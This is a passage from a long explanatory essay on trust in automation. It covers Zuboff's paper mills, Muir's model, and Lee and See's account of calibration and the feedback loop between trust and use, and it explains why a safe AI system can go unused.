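# How trust links an AI system's performance to its adoption, and why a safe system can go unused

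## The claim and its terms: safety, trust, reliance and adoption

Trust in automation is a field of research into why people use, ignore or rely too much on machines that do part of their work. Its early researchers mostly studied industrial controllers and aircraft autopilots, and the same questions now arise with self-driving cars, diagnostic software and chatbots. One argument from the field that matters to anyone building AI systems is that a system can perform well and safely, but its intended users may not use it if they don't believe that it does.

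Some paper mills ran into this problem when they computerised. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School studied three of them and published her findings in her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Lee and See cite the mills in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, as a case of people unwilling to trust automation enough. Some operators rejected the automated controllers, which undercut the controllers' potential benefits.

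The operators had reasons for their mistrust. They used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of its fire, and one, quoted by Lee and See, felt uncomfortable away from those cues. After the change they had numbers on a screen. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, which reconstructs the theory in Zuboff's book, cites her observation that operators felt "a blunt mistrust of the electronic data". One worker told Zuboff that you have to know what a number means if you want to learn to trust the technology.

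Reactions varied. A 1988 review of Zuboff's book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers* in The Christian Science Monitor, mentions workers who depended on a machine they did not trust, and others who relied on the computer so completely that they missed a problem on the floor unless it showed up on screen. Lee and See add that operators who had used computer systems before trusted and accepted the new ones more readily. Zuboff drew all this largely from interviews, which are good evidence of what operators believed but much weaker evidence of how well the controllers ran.

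### Two claims that can come apart

People argue from such cases that trust does not follow automatically from safety or good performance, and that people will not adopt a system they do not trust.

A safe system goes unused for lack of trust only if trust can diverge from performance and people refuse to use systems they distrust. Either condition can hold without the other. If trust tracked performance perfectly and people refused whatever they distrusted, a developer could earn trust just by building a safe system. If trust were unrelated to performance but people used distrusted systems anyway, because an employer required it or they had no alternative, distrust would be unpleasant and perhaps costly, but it would not stop adoption.

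The easier claim to support is that trust can diverge from performance. Lee and See describe an experiment on warning signals in which people responded more slowly once false alarms occurred. Gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowdown, although the alarms had not improved. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) claim more broadly, in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, that a technology's actual safety and the public's confidence in it are "rarely well aligned", and that a perfectly safe system which nobody understands meets either blind acceptance or blanket rejection. They state this as a premise for a proposal about teaching and do not measure it.

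The claim that adoption needs trust is shakier. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about trust between people at work, argues that cooperation does not require trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, or because there is nobody else to work with. People can also use machines they distrust. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a data analyst at a large bank who had little or no trust in the system that supplied most of her information, even when it ran smoothly. She used it anyway, but she kept parallel records and reworked most calculations by hand, so a report took almost twice as long as it should have.

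In a contrasting case from the same paper, a bank installed a system to do routine credit calculations, and six months later none of the department's twenty analysts had ever used it. They saw it as encroaching on their "brain" work, and one objected to letting a machine do the thinking. Nobody in Zuboff's account complains that the calculations were wrong. Proof of the system's accuracy might not have persuaded the analysts to use it, so it would be a mistake to assume that people distrust every system they don't use.

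The weaker claim still holds that trust makes people more likely to use a system, mainly when they have a choice. Lee and See similarly write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

### The four links

Between a system that works and a system in use lies a chain of four links:

actual performance → perceived performance → trust → intention to use → use

Actual performance is how well and how safely the system does its task, as measured without asking users what they think. Perceived performance is how well and how safely a user believes the system does its task. Trust, as Lee and See define it, is a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Intention to use is a stated willingness to use the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire.

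Use can mean reliance or adoption. Reliance is letting the system do a task, or following its advice, on a given occasion. Adoption is the taking up of the system for regular use by a person, an organisation or a whole public. Zuboff's bank adopted its credit system in the sense that it paid for it and installed it, but its analysts never relied on it.

Trustworthiness means the qualities of a system that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. It belongs with actual performance at the start of the chain that leads to adoption. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, found no agreed definition of trust, and noted that some papers treat trustworthiness as an objective property of the automation while others treat it as another subjective judgment. Lee and See take the objective view and equate trustworthiness with the automation's capability.

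The order of the links comes from social psychology. In the 1970s, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein proposed that beliefs form the basis of attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Lee and See apply this sequence to machines, treating a person's view of the system's performance as a belief, trust as an attitude, and reliance as a behaviour.

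The adoption claim depends on how trust is defined. Some researchers define it as a behaviour, the act of making oneself dependent on someone else. That makes "people do not use what they do not trust" true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. If trust is instead an attitude, the claim can be false, and Lee and See describe ways in which trust can fail to lead to use. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or the effort of engaging it may outweigh the benefit. Workload and self-confidence (a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system) also affect behaviour, so a researcher who infers trust from behaviour alone will mistake their effects for trust.

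### Attitude or willingness

Mayer and colleagues define trust as one person's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important for them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other person. They distinguish this willingness to take a risk from actually taking it, so their definition, like Lee and See's, separates trust from reliance. In Ajzen and Fishbein's sequence, Lee and See place trust at the stage of attitude, while Mayer and colleagues place it at the later stage of intention.

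*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) combines the two definitions. It renames Lee and See's attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and treats it as the gains and losses a person expects with the system's help. The person weighs these against "perceived risk", the gains and losses they expect without that help, and the result is the willingness that Mayer and colleagues call trust.

Their example is a driver on the usual road to work. An accident has just blocked every lane, and a navigation system that can forecast traffic recommends the next exit. Taking the exit would get the driver to work early, and staying would almost certainly make them late. But the driver believes the reverse, perhaps because of a bad experience with the system or a quick trip through traffic last week, and stays on the road. A good system goes unused because the driver misjudges both the system and the road,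 though either error alone can lead to the wrong decision. In a second scenario, the driver judges the system accurately but underestimates their own navigating, and so follows advice they should have ignored.

These differences in definition affect what researchers measure. A questionnaire that measures trust as willingness also measures much of intention, so a strong correlation between "trust" and "intention to use" is partly built in. Published work also mixes up the definitions. Haritz and colleagues credit Lee and See with defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is Mayer and colleagues' wording, and Sheridan's definition combines the readiness to accept vulnerability, the stated intention and the act of use. Before comparing "trust" across studies, it helps to check what participants were asked.

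### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined the standard terms for how people go wrong in using automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the automation properly or to bias their decisions towards it. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who operate it.

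Misuse can do as much harm as disuse, and Lee and See give examples. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take control as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that the automated navigation had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the alarmed condition is. In a hypothetical system, a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of fault-free hours. Over a thousand hours, it will sound about once for a real fault and about ten times for nothing. Although the alarm is 99% accurate by either measure, about ten of every eleven alarms the operator hears are false. An operator who starts ignoring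 the alarm is responding sensibly to what they have seen, but will still miss the real fault when it comes.

Judging either disuse or trust requires measuring what the system can do. Rejecting a system counts as disuse only if the system would have helped, and rejecting a bad one is good judgment. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how closely trust matches the system's capability. Without independent performance data, nobody can tell whether a low trust score indicates a problem.

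### Why users cannot see safety for themselves

A person can tell within a few days whether a navigation system finds good routes. Safety is harder to judge, because calling a system safe usually means it fails less often than the alternative, and the failures that matter most are rare.

Driving is the most fully worked-out example. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, uses human drivers as the benchmark, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The government's estimate for 2025 is almost the same, at 1.10, or 36,640 deaths (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*).

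Kalra and Paddock then asked how many miles without a single death would show that an autonomous car matches that benchmark. If $R$ is the probability of getting through one mile without a death, the probability of getting through $n$ miles is $R^n$. A run of $n$ deathless miles therefore supports the benchmark with confidence $C = 1 - R^n$, which gives

$n = \ln(1-C) / \ln(R)$

With a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, $n$ is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would be enough only if no one died. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take some 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. This would take even longer with safer cars, because deaths would be rarer.

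A large enough fleet can eventually collect such mileage, as operators of driverless taxis are trying to do, but one passenger cannot. Someone who rides 12,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 600,000 miles. At the human rate, the chance of a death occurring in those miles is roughly 1 in 150, and in a car twice as safe it is 1 in 300. Nearly every passenger in either car will see no deaths, so they can't tell from their own experience which car is safer. Even reported crashes of any kind, at 190 per 100 million miles, happen only about once in half a million miles.

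When failures are too rare for users to notice, their beliefs about safety have to come from published statistics, news reports, other people or the feel of the ride. Better engineering cannot fix this weak link between actual and perceived performance. The link should be much stronger for a machine that fails often enough for its operator to notice, so findings from one kind of system may not carry over to the other.

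### Which studies test which links

Hardly any study follows the whole chain. Use is ambiguous evidence about trust, even though it seems the most solid thing to measure. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that workload or a configuration error can stop people from using a system they intended to use, so researchers have to control for such obstacles before they infer anything about trust from use. The table shows which parts of the chain each kind of study can cover.

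| Kind of study | Actual → perceived performance | Perceived performance → trust | Trust → intention | Intention → use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment in which the researcher sets the performance | Yes | Yes | Usually skipped; goes from trust straight to reliance | Reliance on the task, not adoption |
| Survey | No | Yes, as a correlation | Yes, as a correlation | No |
| Safety and usage records of a deployed system, with opinion polls | In part, by comparing records with polls | Rarely | Rarely | Measures use, seldom the same people's intentions |
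| Field study of a workplace | Only if someone measured the system independently | In part, through interviews | In part, through interviews | Yes, for that workplace |
| Systematic review | As far as the pooled studies do | As far as the pooled studies do | As far as the pooled studies do | As far as the pooled studies do |

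## Theory: Muir's account of how trust in a machine forms

When a plant is automated, its operator's work shifts from manual control towards judgement. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) listed two kinds of task that automation leaves to the operator, who may have to monitor the system and, if it stops working correctly, call a more experienced colleague or take over. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the ability to diagnose the fault. Researchers call this kind of work supervisory control.

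A supervisor can often switch part of the process between automatic and manual control, and either choice can be a mistake. Leaving a faulty controller in charge may spoil a batch or damage the plant, while taking over from a good one adds work and probably makes the result worse. Checking everything the controller does would take about as much effort as running the process by hand, so the supervisor has to choose without full knowledge. According to Lee and See, the engineer Thomas Sheridan had argued since the 1970s that trust may guide how people deal with automation, as it guides how they deal with each other.

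Bonnie Muir, a researcher at the University of Toronto, turned this suggestion into a model in two papers, from 1987 and 1994. She built it by crossing a sociologist's theory of what people expect when they trust with a psychological theory of how trust grows between romantic partners. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, credits her with first proposing that trust in machines develops much as trust between people does. (This is Jieun Lee, who re-ran Muir's experiments for a doctoral thesis, not the Lee of Lee and See.)

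### What a trusting person expects

The sociologist Bernard Barber argued in 1983 that trust consists of at least three kinds of expectation. The most general is persistence, the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue, with physical laws holding, living things surviving, and people mostly behaving decently. Technical competence is the expectation that someone will perform their role well, as a patient expects of a surgeon. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that someone with a duty to us will put our interests ahead of their own. A surgeon can meet one expectation and fail another, for instance by operating skillfully on a patient who did not need the operation.

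Muir kept all three and adapted them to machines. To explain what competence involves, she used a distinction from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who divided human performance into skilled routine, following rules in familiar situations, and reasoning from knowledge when no rule fits. The distinction is useful because a machine can be excellent at one of these and very poor at another. An autopilot may hold a course better than any pilot but be unable to handle a fault its designers never thought of.

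### How trust grows between partners

The other half of the model comes from a 1985 study of couples by the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna. They proposed that trust starts with predictability, when one partner learns that the other behaves consistently. It moves on to dependability as attention shifts from particular acts to the kind of person the partner is. Finally it becomes faith, a feeling of security that lets people "go beyond the available evidence" and expect a partner to care for them in situations the couple has never faced.

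The evidence that trust develops through these stages in order was thin. Some forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the study seriously under-powered, meaning that it had too few participants for firm conclusions, and advises readers to treat its results as preliminary. The couples were also well established when they answered the questionnaire, so the researchers did not watch anyone's trust pass from one stage to the next. Rempel adds that research on how trust develops is still scarce. The order Muir borrowed was a plausible hypothesis that nobody had yet observed in couples or in people working with machines.

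### The two theories combined

Muir made Barber's expectations the rows of a table and the stages of a relationship the columns. Lee reproduces it in full, and this is a simplified version:

| Expectation | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Events conform to natural laws | Nature is lawful | Natural laws will stay the same |
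| Technical competence | The machine behaves predictably | The machine is dependable by nature | The machine will go on being dependable |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The machine consistently behaves responsibly | The machine is responsible by nature | The machine will go on being responsible |

The full table splits persistence into physical, biological and moral parts. In the moral part, Muir says people expect both humans and computers to act "decently".

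A hypothetical example shows how the cells work. An operator has just started using a controller that keeps the steam pressure in a paper mill's boiler at a set value.

The persistence row describes an expectation people rarely notice in daily life. The operator expects more fuel to produce more steam, today and next year. Few people would call this trust, but if this relationship did not hold, the operator could learn nothing from past shifts about future ones.

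Most of the change in the operator's trust happens in the competence row. In the first weeks the operator notices that whenever a paper machine draws extra steam, the pressure dips, the controller feeds in more fuel, and the pressure recovers. Soon the operator can say in advance what the controller will do, which is predictability. Some months later, after a spell of wet fuel and the replacement of a sensor, the operator no longer thinks about separate episodes and regards the controller as a good one. This is dependability, which for Muir is a judgment about the whole machine and not any one of its parts. The mill then plans a new grade of paper that will draw steam in a pattern nobody has seen before, and if the operator expects the controller to cope with that too, the operator has faith in it.

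A boiler controller can show fiduciary responsibility by cutting the fuel when the water runs low, which protects the crew but stops production. An operator who sees this happen every time can predict it. They may then conclude that the controller generally puts safety before output, and eventually expect it to do so in an emergency that nobody has rehearsed.

Muir predicted that people's trust in an unfamiliar machine would develop along the columns from left to right, from predictability to dependability to faith. This is plausible because people seem to need repeated acts before they can infer a disposition, and a disposition before they can project it into new situations. But when Muir and Neville Moray tested the prediction on a simulated milk pasteurizer, they found the reverse order. Lee and See suggest keeping the three columns but treating them as kinds of information about a machine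 (its performance, process and purpose) that a person may acquire in any order.

### What the operator never sees

The reversed order does not affect the part of the model that matters most for explaining why a safe system can go unused. Every cell in the table holds something that a person has seen or inferred, so the machine's actual performance can affect trust only through what the operator notices or concludes. The model therefore implies that trust may not match performance.

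Someone who rides in two driverless cars, one twice as safe as the other, will almost certainly see no deaths in either. If they know nothing else about the cars, then on Muir's account they have no reason to trust the safer one more.

The words "or inferred" matter because someone who has never seen a safety feature do anything can still read a test report, hear an engineer's explanation or rely on the maker's reputation. Everett, Claessens and colleagues take a similar view of newer systems in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, which includes the principle that trust in AI "is inferred". So a hidden property can produce trust once credible evidence of it reaches the user, but engineers who only improve a system should not expect trust to follow.

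Inference can also weaken the link between performance and trust, because people who see the same events may draw different conclusions from them. Rempel and Paul Miller followed couples over two years and found that changes in trust depended less on how a partner had behaved in a conflict than on the motives the other partner read into the behaviour. If people read machines in a similar way, those who see the same performance record will not all trust the machine equally.

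The model describes only trust, so it does not imply that people refuse to use machines they distrust. Lee cites 1994 work by Victor Riley which suggests that risk and mental workload may influence the choice between automatic and manual control more than trust does.

### Calibrating trust

Muir wanted designers to match people's trust to what a machine can do, not simply to increase it. Lee and See cite her 1987 paper as one of their sources for the idea of calibration. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, summarises the paper's advice as four recommendations.

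Muir's first recommendation was to make a system's trustworthiness easier to perceive, by training users in how it works and designing it so that they can interpret its decisions. A display for the boiler controller could show the sensor readings the controller is using and the fuel it is about to add, as well as the resulting pressure. An operator could then spot a bad reading before it led to a bad outcome.

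She also advised giving users realistic expectations of a system by clearly defining the limits of its performance and showing them how reliable it is. People who expect perfection may abandon a useful machine when it makes a mistake, and Lee cites a 2002 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues for this effect. Operators who are told beforehand that most of an alarm's warnings will be false, and what the consequences of missing a real fault would be, have a reason to keep responding.

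Muir's third recommendation was to help users become better at deciding which tasks to give the machine, and to give the human clearly greater authority over decisions about the task. That authority presumably helps trust as well as safety, because an operator who can take back control at any moment risks less by leaving the controller on.

Finally, she recommended finding out why a particular person trusts the machine too much or too little, and correcting the mistaken belief in training. An operator who overrates the controller because it has never failed needs to practise on failures. If an operator underrates it because an older model used to fail, training should show what has changed. A general campaign to build confidence would help the second operator but make the first more dangerous.

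In 1994 Muir added that managers should introduce an automatic system carefully and limit errors in the early stages, when mistrust can form. Lee cites a 2012 study by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which early errors reduced both trust and use. But if managers limit early errors by starting with easy conditions, the operator will see the machine perform unusually well and may trust it too much when conditions get harder. Managers can avoid this by fixing faults before the launch, or by telling operators that the early conditions are easy.

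Muir also warned that distrust is particularly hard to overcome, especially after a system people trusted has failed them. A study of 82 couples by Rempel and Holmes suggests a reason. Some people first recalled a time when their partner had been responsive, and others a time when their partner had let them down. Each couple then discussed a difficult issue in their relationship, and each partner watched a recording and rated the other's behaviour. High-trust partners gave their most positive ratings after recalling a disappointment, as if they had absorbed it into a good overall picture. Medium-trust partners who had recalled a good occasion rated the behaviour more positively than a control group did, but rated the motives behind it more negatively. Low-trust partners rated behaviour most negatively, whatever they had recalled. So people seem to fit new evidence to the trust they already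 have. The study was of couples, though, and Muir's warning about machines needs separate evidence.

Rempel now separates distrust from a lack of trust. People with very little trust do not know what to expect, while people who distrust are confident that the outcome will be bad. This matters for Muir's advice, because an operator who doesn't know what a controller will do can learn from a demonstration, but one who is sure that it will fail may put a success down to luck.

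### A theory of motives for machines without any

One objection to this account is that faith, in the theory of close relationships, is faith in a partner's motives, and a boiler controller has none. Lee and See call this a fundamental challenge to extending theories of trust between people to automation. Loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people, and all of them presuppose intentions. Trust between people also runs both ways, since each person knows the other is judging them and may behave well to earn trust, whereas a controller has no awareness of its operator's judgment.

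Experiments confirm that people treat human and machine partners somewhat differently. Lee and See describe one in which Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues had participants run a simulated plant and decide whether to hand over control of a pump. Both conditions used the same automatic controller, but in one, participants believed it was a second operator. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed person, but this concern had no such effect when they knew they were dealing with a machine. The difference must therefore have come from what participants believed about their partner. *How Humans Judge Machines* compared Americans' reactions to scenarios in which either a person or a machine acted, and found that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

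If that is right, the objection weakens the responsibility row of Muir's table and the "motives" in the last column. It has almost no effect on the competence row, because expecting a controller to hold the pressure steady requires no view about what the controller wants. In their pasteurizer experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. They concluded that models of trust between people capture "some important aspects" of trust in machines, which is a more modest claim than that the two are alike.

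One reply to the objection is that a thing does not need motives to be trusted. Rempel holds that trust is basically a degree of certainty that the future will unfold as expected, so people can trust almost anything, including self-driving cars and artificial intelligence. This definition lets the word apply to machines, but it drops the expectation of being cared for, which distinguished faith from a confident prediction.

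Lee and See give a better reply. A machine has no intentions of its own, but it embodies those of the people who designed it. The boiler operator can sensibly ask whether the controller's makers put the crew's safety before output, because this affects what the controller will do when the water runs low. Ingram collects related arguments that an automated system reflects the competence and biases of its designers, and that people's trust in a mass-produced system may be inseparable from their trust in its brand.

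This reply makes sense of the responsibility row but changes its subject. The operator now trusts a company, through its product, and judges it on different evidence, such as its reputation, its past conduct and what it stands to gain. People can have this evidence before they ever see the machine run, so this kind of trust need not come after predictability and dependability. Lee and See also note that people may attribute motives to the machine itself as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. A user who believes a talking machine has good intentions of its own has filled in the last column of Muir's table with a false belief, and may trust the machine more than it deserves.

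The reply is also weaker for software that learns its behaviour from data. The makers of the boiler controller wrote the rule that cuts the fuel, so their intentions are good evidence of what it will do. The makers of a trained system choose its data and training goals but do not write out its behaviour, so it may not do what they intended. Their good intentions are still worth something to a user, but cannot replace evidence of how the system performs.

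## Theory: Lee and See on trust, reliance and unused automation

In a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*, John Lee and Katrina See of the University of Iowa combined studies of couples, companies and control rooms into a single model of trust in automation. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that other researchers cite the review mostly for its terms for well-matched and badly matched trust. The model also contains a loop between trust and use, which better explains why a good system can go unused.

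### What people know about a machine

Lee and See describe trust in terms of three kinds of information, rather than Muir's stages. Performance information is about what the automation does, including its current and past reliability. Process information is about how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose information is about why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended.

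For the boiler controller, a month's log of steam pressure is performance information. A diagram showing how much fuel the controller adds for a given drop in pressure is process information, and a manual stating that its makers designed it for wood waste, not oil, is purpose information. An operator can read the manual before the controller has ever run. Lee and See explain Muir and Moray's finding that faith came first in the same way. The operators in that study had read a description of what the automation was for but had no history of its performance.

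People also infer one kind of information from another. An operator who watches the controller recover from several dips may conclude that its method is sound, and one who understands the method can guess how it will handle a new grade of paper. Trust suffers when the kinds of information conflict, as when the manual specifies steady pressure but the gauge swings. Drawing on research about people, Lee and See expect trust based on several kinds of information to be more robust than trust based on one, which would explain why trust in automation looks robust in some studies and fragile in others.

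Passengers cannot judge a driverless taxi's safety from their own rides, so information about process and purpose matters most: how the car detects pedestrians, how the company tests it, and what the company stands to lose.

### How information turns into trust

Lee and See describe three ways people use information to form trust, which can all operate at once. One is analytic, where a person reasons from evidence, for instance by estimating how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Lee and See think theories that explain trust this way overstate how much people calculate, since even experts rarely do so consciously.

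The analogical route takes less effort. A person places the machine in a category and trusts it accordingly, much as people trust an engineer they have never met because they know how the profession trains and regulates its members. Reputation and gossip work this way too. But trust based on a category can collapse when the category stops applying. In one study that Lee and See cite, people who had dealt with each other under a binding contract trusted each other substantially less once the contract was gone.

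Lee and See give most weight to the affective route, in which trust comes from feeling. They hold that feelings influence reasoning about trust more than reasoning influences feelings. Part of their evidence is a set of gambling experiments by Antoine Bechara and colleagues, in which healthy players began to avoid the risky choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex could still reason well but played much worse. These experiments tested choice under uncertainty in general, so they are only weak evidence about trust in machines. A survey of over 1,400 people on the credibility of websites is more relevant. Credibility depended heavily on how fast a site responded, whether it listed a physical address and whether it showed photographs of the organisation, none of which proves that its contents are accurate.

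The affective route complicates the chain from performance to use, because a system's look and manner can raise or lower trust directly, even if people's beliefs about its performance stay the same. A clumsy interface can lead people to trust a good system less than they should, and a polished one can lead them to trust a bad system too much.

### When trust fits the machine

Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis of a graph and capability on the horizontal axis, with a diagonal line marking the points where the two match. People above the line trust the automation more than its capability warrants, which may lead to misuse, while people below it trust the automation too little, which may lead to disuse. Lee and See call any shortfall in trust "distrust", so their term also covers the mere lack of trust that Rempel distinguishes from distrust.

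Calibration is how close a person's trust is to the diagonal. Resolution is how finely their trust separates better machines from worse ones. Suppose three controllers hold the pressure steady 60%, 80% and 99% of the time, and an operator rates their trust in them at 78, 80 and 82 out of 100. On the graph, this poor resolution appears as an almost flat line that crosses the diagonal near the middle controller. The operator's trust is well calibrated for that controller, but too high for the worst and too low for the best.

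Specificity is how closely an operator's trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the controller under a steady load but take over when the boiler starts from cold, because they know it handles cold starts badly. An operator with high temporal specificity lowers their trust within the hour when a sensor begins to drift, and raises it after the repair. An operator with low specificity trusts or distrusts the machine as a whole, so their level of trust will be wrong for some of its functions some of the time.

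A weakness of the graph is that trust and capability have no common unit. A person who rates their trust at seven out of ten does not necessarily expect the machine to work 70% of the time, so a researcher cannot tell from the rating alone whether it lies above or below the diagonal. Testing whether trust rises and falls with capability is much safer. This measures resolution or specificity, but it may not show whether people trust too much overall.

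A person's trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. Baltes and colleagues describe a distinction philosophers draw between well-grounded trust, which matches what the trusted party is like, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Either can occur without the other. Someone may have justified trust in a system because of excellent performance reports that turn out to be forged. Someone else may trust the safer of two cars because they like the badge. That trust is calibrated for now, but the next car with the same badge may be worse.

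### The loop between trust and use

Trust affects whether people use a machine, and using it affects their trust. Operators who do not trust a system are unlikely to use it, so they see little of what it can do and their trust is unlikely to grow. A good system can therefore go unused indefinitely, even though each step in this loop is reasonable.

The loop can also increase trust. Operators tend to watch a highly trusted machine less often, so they may miss occasional faults and trust it even more. Disuse and misuse can therefore grow from the same process, and a small initial difference can lead one person to disuse and another to misuse. Lee and See suggest this as a reason why operators in Lee and Moray's experiments could settle into fully automatic or fully manual control, and why they differed so much.

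How hard the loop is to escape depends on what the machine does. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens sorted automation into four types, according to whether it gathers information, analyses it, selects a decision or carries out an action. Software that highlights possible targets on a screen is the information-gathering type. An operator can search the raw image without relying on the highlights and still notice how often they were right.

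When an operator runs a pump by hand, its automatic controller is off, so nobody finds out what the controller would have done. Lee and See think this may be part of the reason trust didn't fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiments after the automation became reliable again. Similarly, people who always drive themselves gather no first-hand evidence about driverless cars.

Reputation, gossip and features of the interface can still reach a non-user, and any of them can mislead.

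### What else decides reliance

In Lee and See's model, workload, self-confidence, effort and lack of time can all keep people from using a machine they trust. The model also includes perceived risk and the urge to explore. People who want to explore will knowingly accept a worse result to find out how a machine behaves, so they can enter the loop between trust and use by using the machine before they trust it.

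Self-confidence has an especially direct effect on reliance, since operators lean towards manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine. They can misjudge this comparison, as in a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens that Lee and See cite. People had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system, although the system's performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good. A questionnaire that covers only trust in the system doesn't measure self-confidence.

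Conversely, if an operator has a bad week at the manual controls, their self-confidence may drop below their trust in the controller, and they may switch it on even though their opinion of it has not changed.

### A simplified illustration

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the loop can separate two people who face the same system. Trust, $T$, is a number between 0 and 1. After each use, the person updates it by the rule

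$T_{\text{new}} = T + 0.3\,(\text{outcome} - T)$

where the outcome is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. Both people have a self-confidence of 0.6, and they use the system only while their trust is higher than that. A starts with trust of 0.65 and B with 0.55.

| Person and events | Start | After use 1 | After use 2 | After use 3 | After use 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, system always succeeds | 0.65 | 0.755 | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.916 |
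| A, system fails on first use | 0.65 | 0.455 | Has stopped | – | – |
| A, system fails on fourth use | 0.65 | 0.755 | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.616 |
| B | 0.55 | Never uses it | – | – | – |

A failure on any of the first three uses brings A's trust below 0.6 and A stops using the system, but A keeps using it if the same failure comes after three successes. If the system works nine times in ten, about 27% of people like A will give up within three uses, and if it works 99 times in 100, about 3% will. Improving the system would keep more people like A but gain none like B, because they never use it and so never experience the improvement.

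A small change would be enough for B to start using the system. One successful trial, perhaps required by a manager, would raise B's trust to 0.685, and B would then keep using it voluntarily. A colleague's recommendation might also be enough, as might a fall in B's self-confidence to below 0.55.

The rate of 0.3 sets how fast trust responds, which is a form of temporal specificity. At a rate of 0.05, A's trust would drop only to 0.6175 after a failure on first use, and A would keep using the system. But a slow response is a disadvantage when a system breaks down for good. Starting from trust of 0.88, a person would stop after eight failures in a row at the slower rate, compared with two at the faster rate.

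The rule has some support, since Lee and Moray found that trust changed gradually after a fault, roughly along an exponential curve. But it treats success and failure alike, while Lee and See report that a machine's worst behaviour tends to dominate people's trust in it. Giving failures more weight would make A's first few uses even more precarious. Real beliefs may also change less smoothly than the rule implies. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of people working with AI, found that corrective feedback often fails to shift the beliefs people report. It suggests several possible reasons, including that early impressions anchor later ones and that people tire of repeatedly reporting their beliefs. If beliefs do change less smoothly, the rule may describe the average of a group better than it describes any one member.

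### Capable machines and understandable ones

Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from "trustable" automation, which helps people trust it to the right degree. The two can conflict because the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. When the result depends on people and machine working together, a simpler, less capable system might therefore do better. Lee and See raised this as a research question and did not test it.

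In a hypothetical example, an operator working by hand makes the right decision 80% of the time. An opaque system is right 95% of the time, but the operator uses it for only 40% of decisions, so together they get 86% right. A simpler system is right 90% of the time and the operator uses it for 90% of decisions, so together they get 89% right. The simpler system gives a better combined result even though it is less accurate. The difference could be larger if the operator understood the simpler system well enough to know which decisions to make by hand.

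The calculation assumes that people use what they understand, but at least one field experiment found the opposite. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes research co-authored by Kate Kellogg at Tapestry, a fashion company where staff decide how many of each product to send to each store. Some staff received recommendations from an algorithm they could understand, and others from one they could not. Staff showed less aversion to the algorithm they could not understand. One possible explanation is that people who can see how a recommendation was made find more in it to disagree with.

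Baltes and colleagues report a similar pattern in research on explainable AI, where explanations do not consistently raise trust and in many cases lower it. They point out that an explanation should lower trust when it exposes an error, and that some people trust a system more just because it appears to explain itself. Helping people understand a system is therefore an unreliable way to get them to use it. Lee and See argued for it because it helps people judge when to use the system, and an experiment that counts only how often staff accept advice cannot show whether they were right.

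### Formal models of learning and checking

Lee and See described their loop in words and a diagram, and other researchers have since modeled parts of it mathematically. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a person who supervises a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor finds out whether the machine was right only if they act. Without a biopsy, their belief about the machine's accuracy doesn't change.

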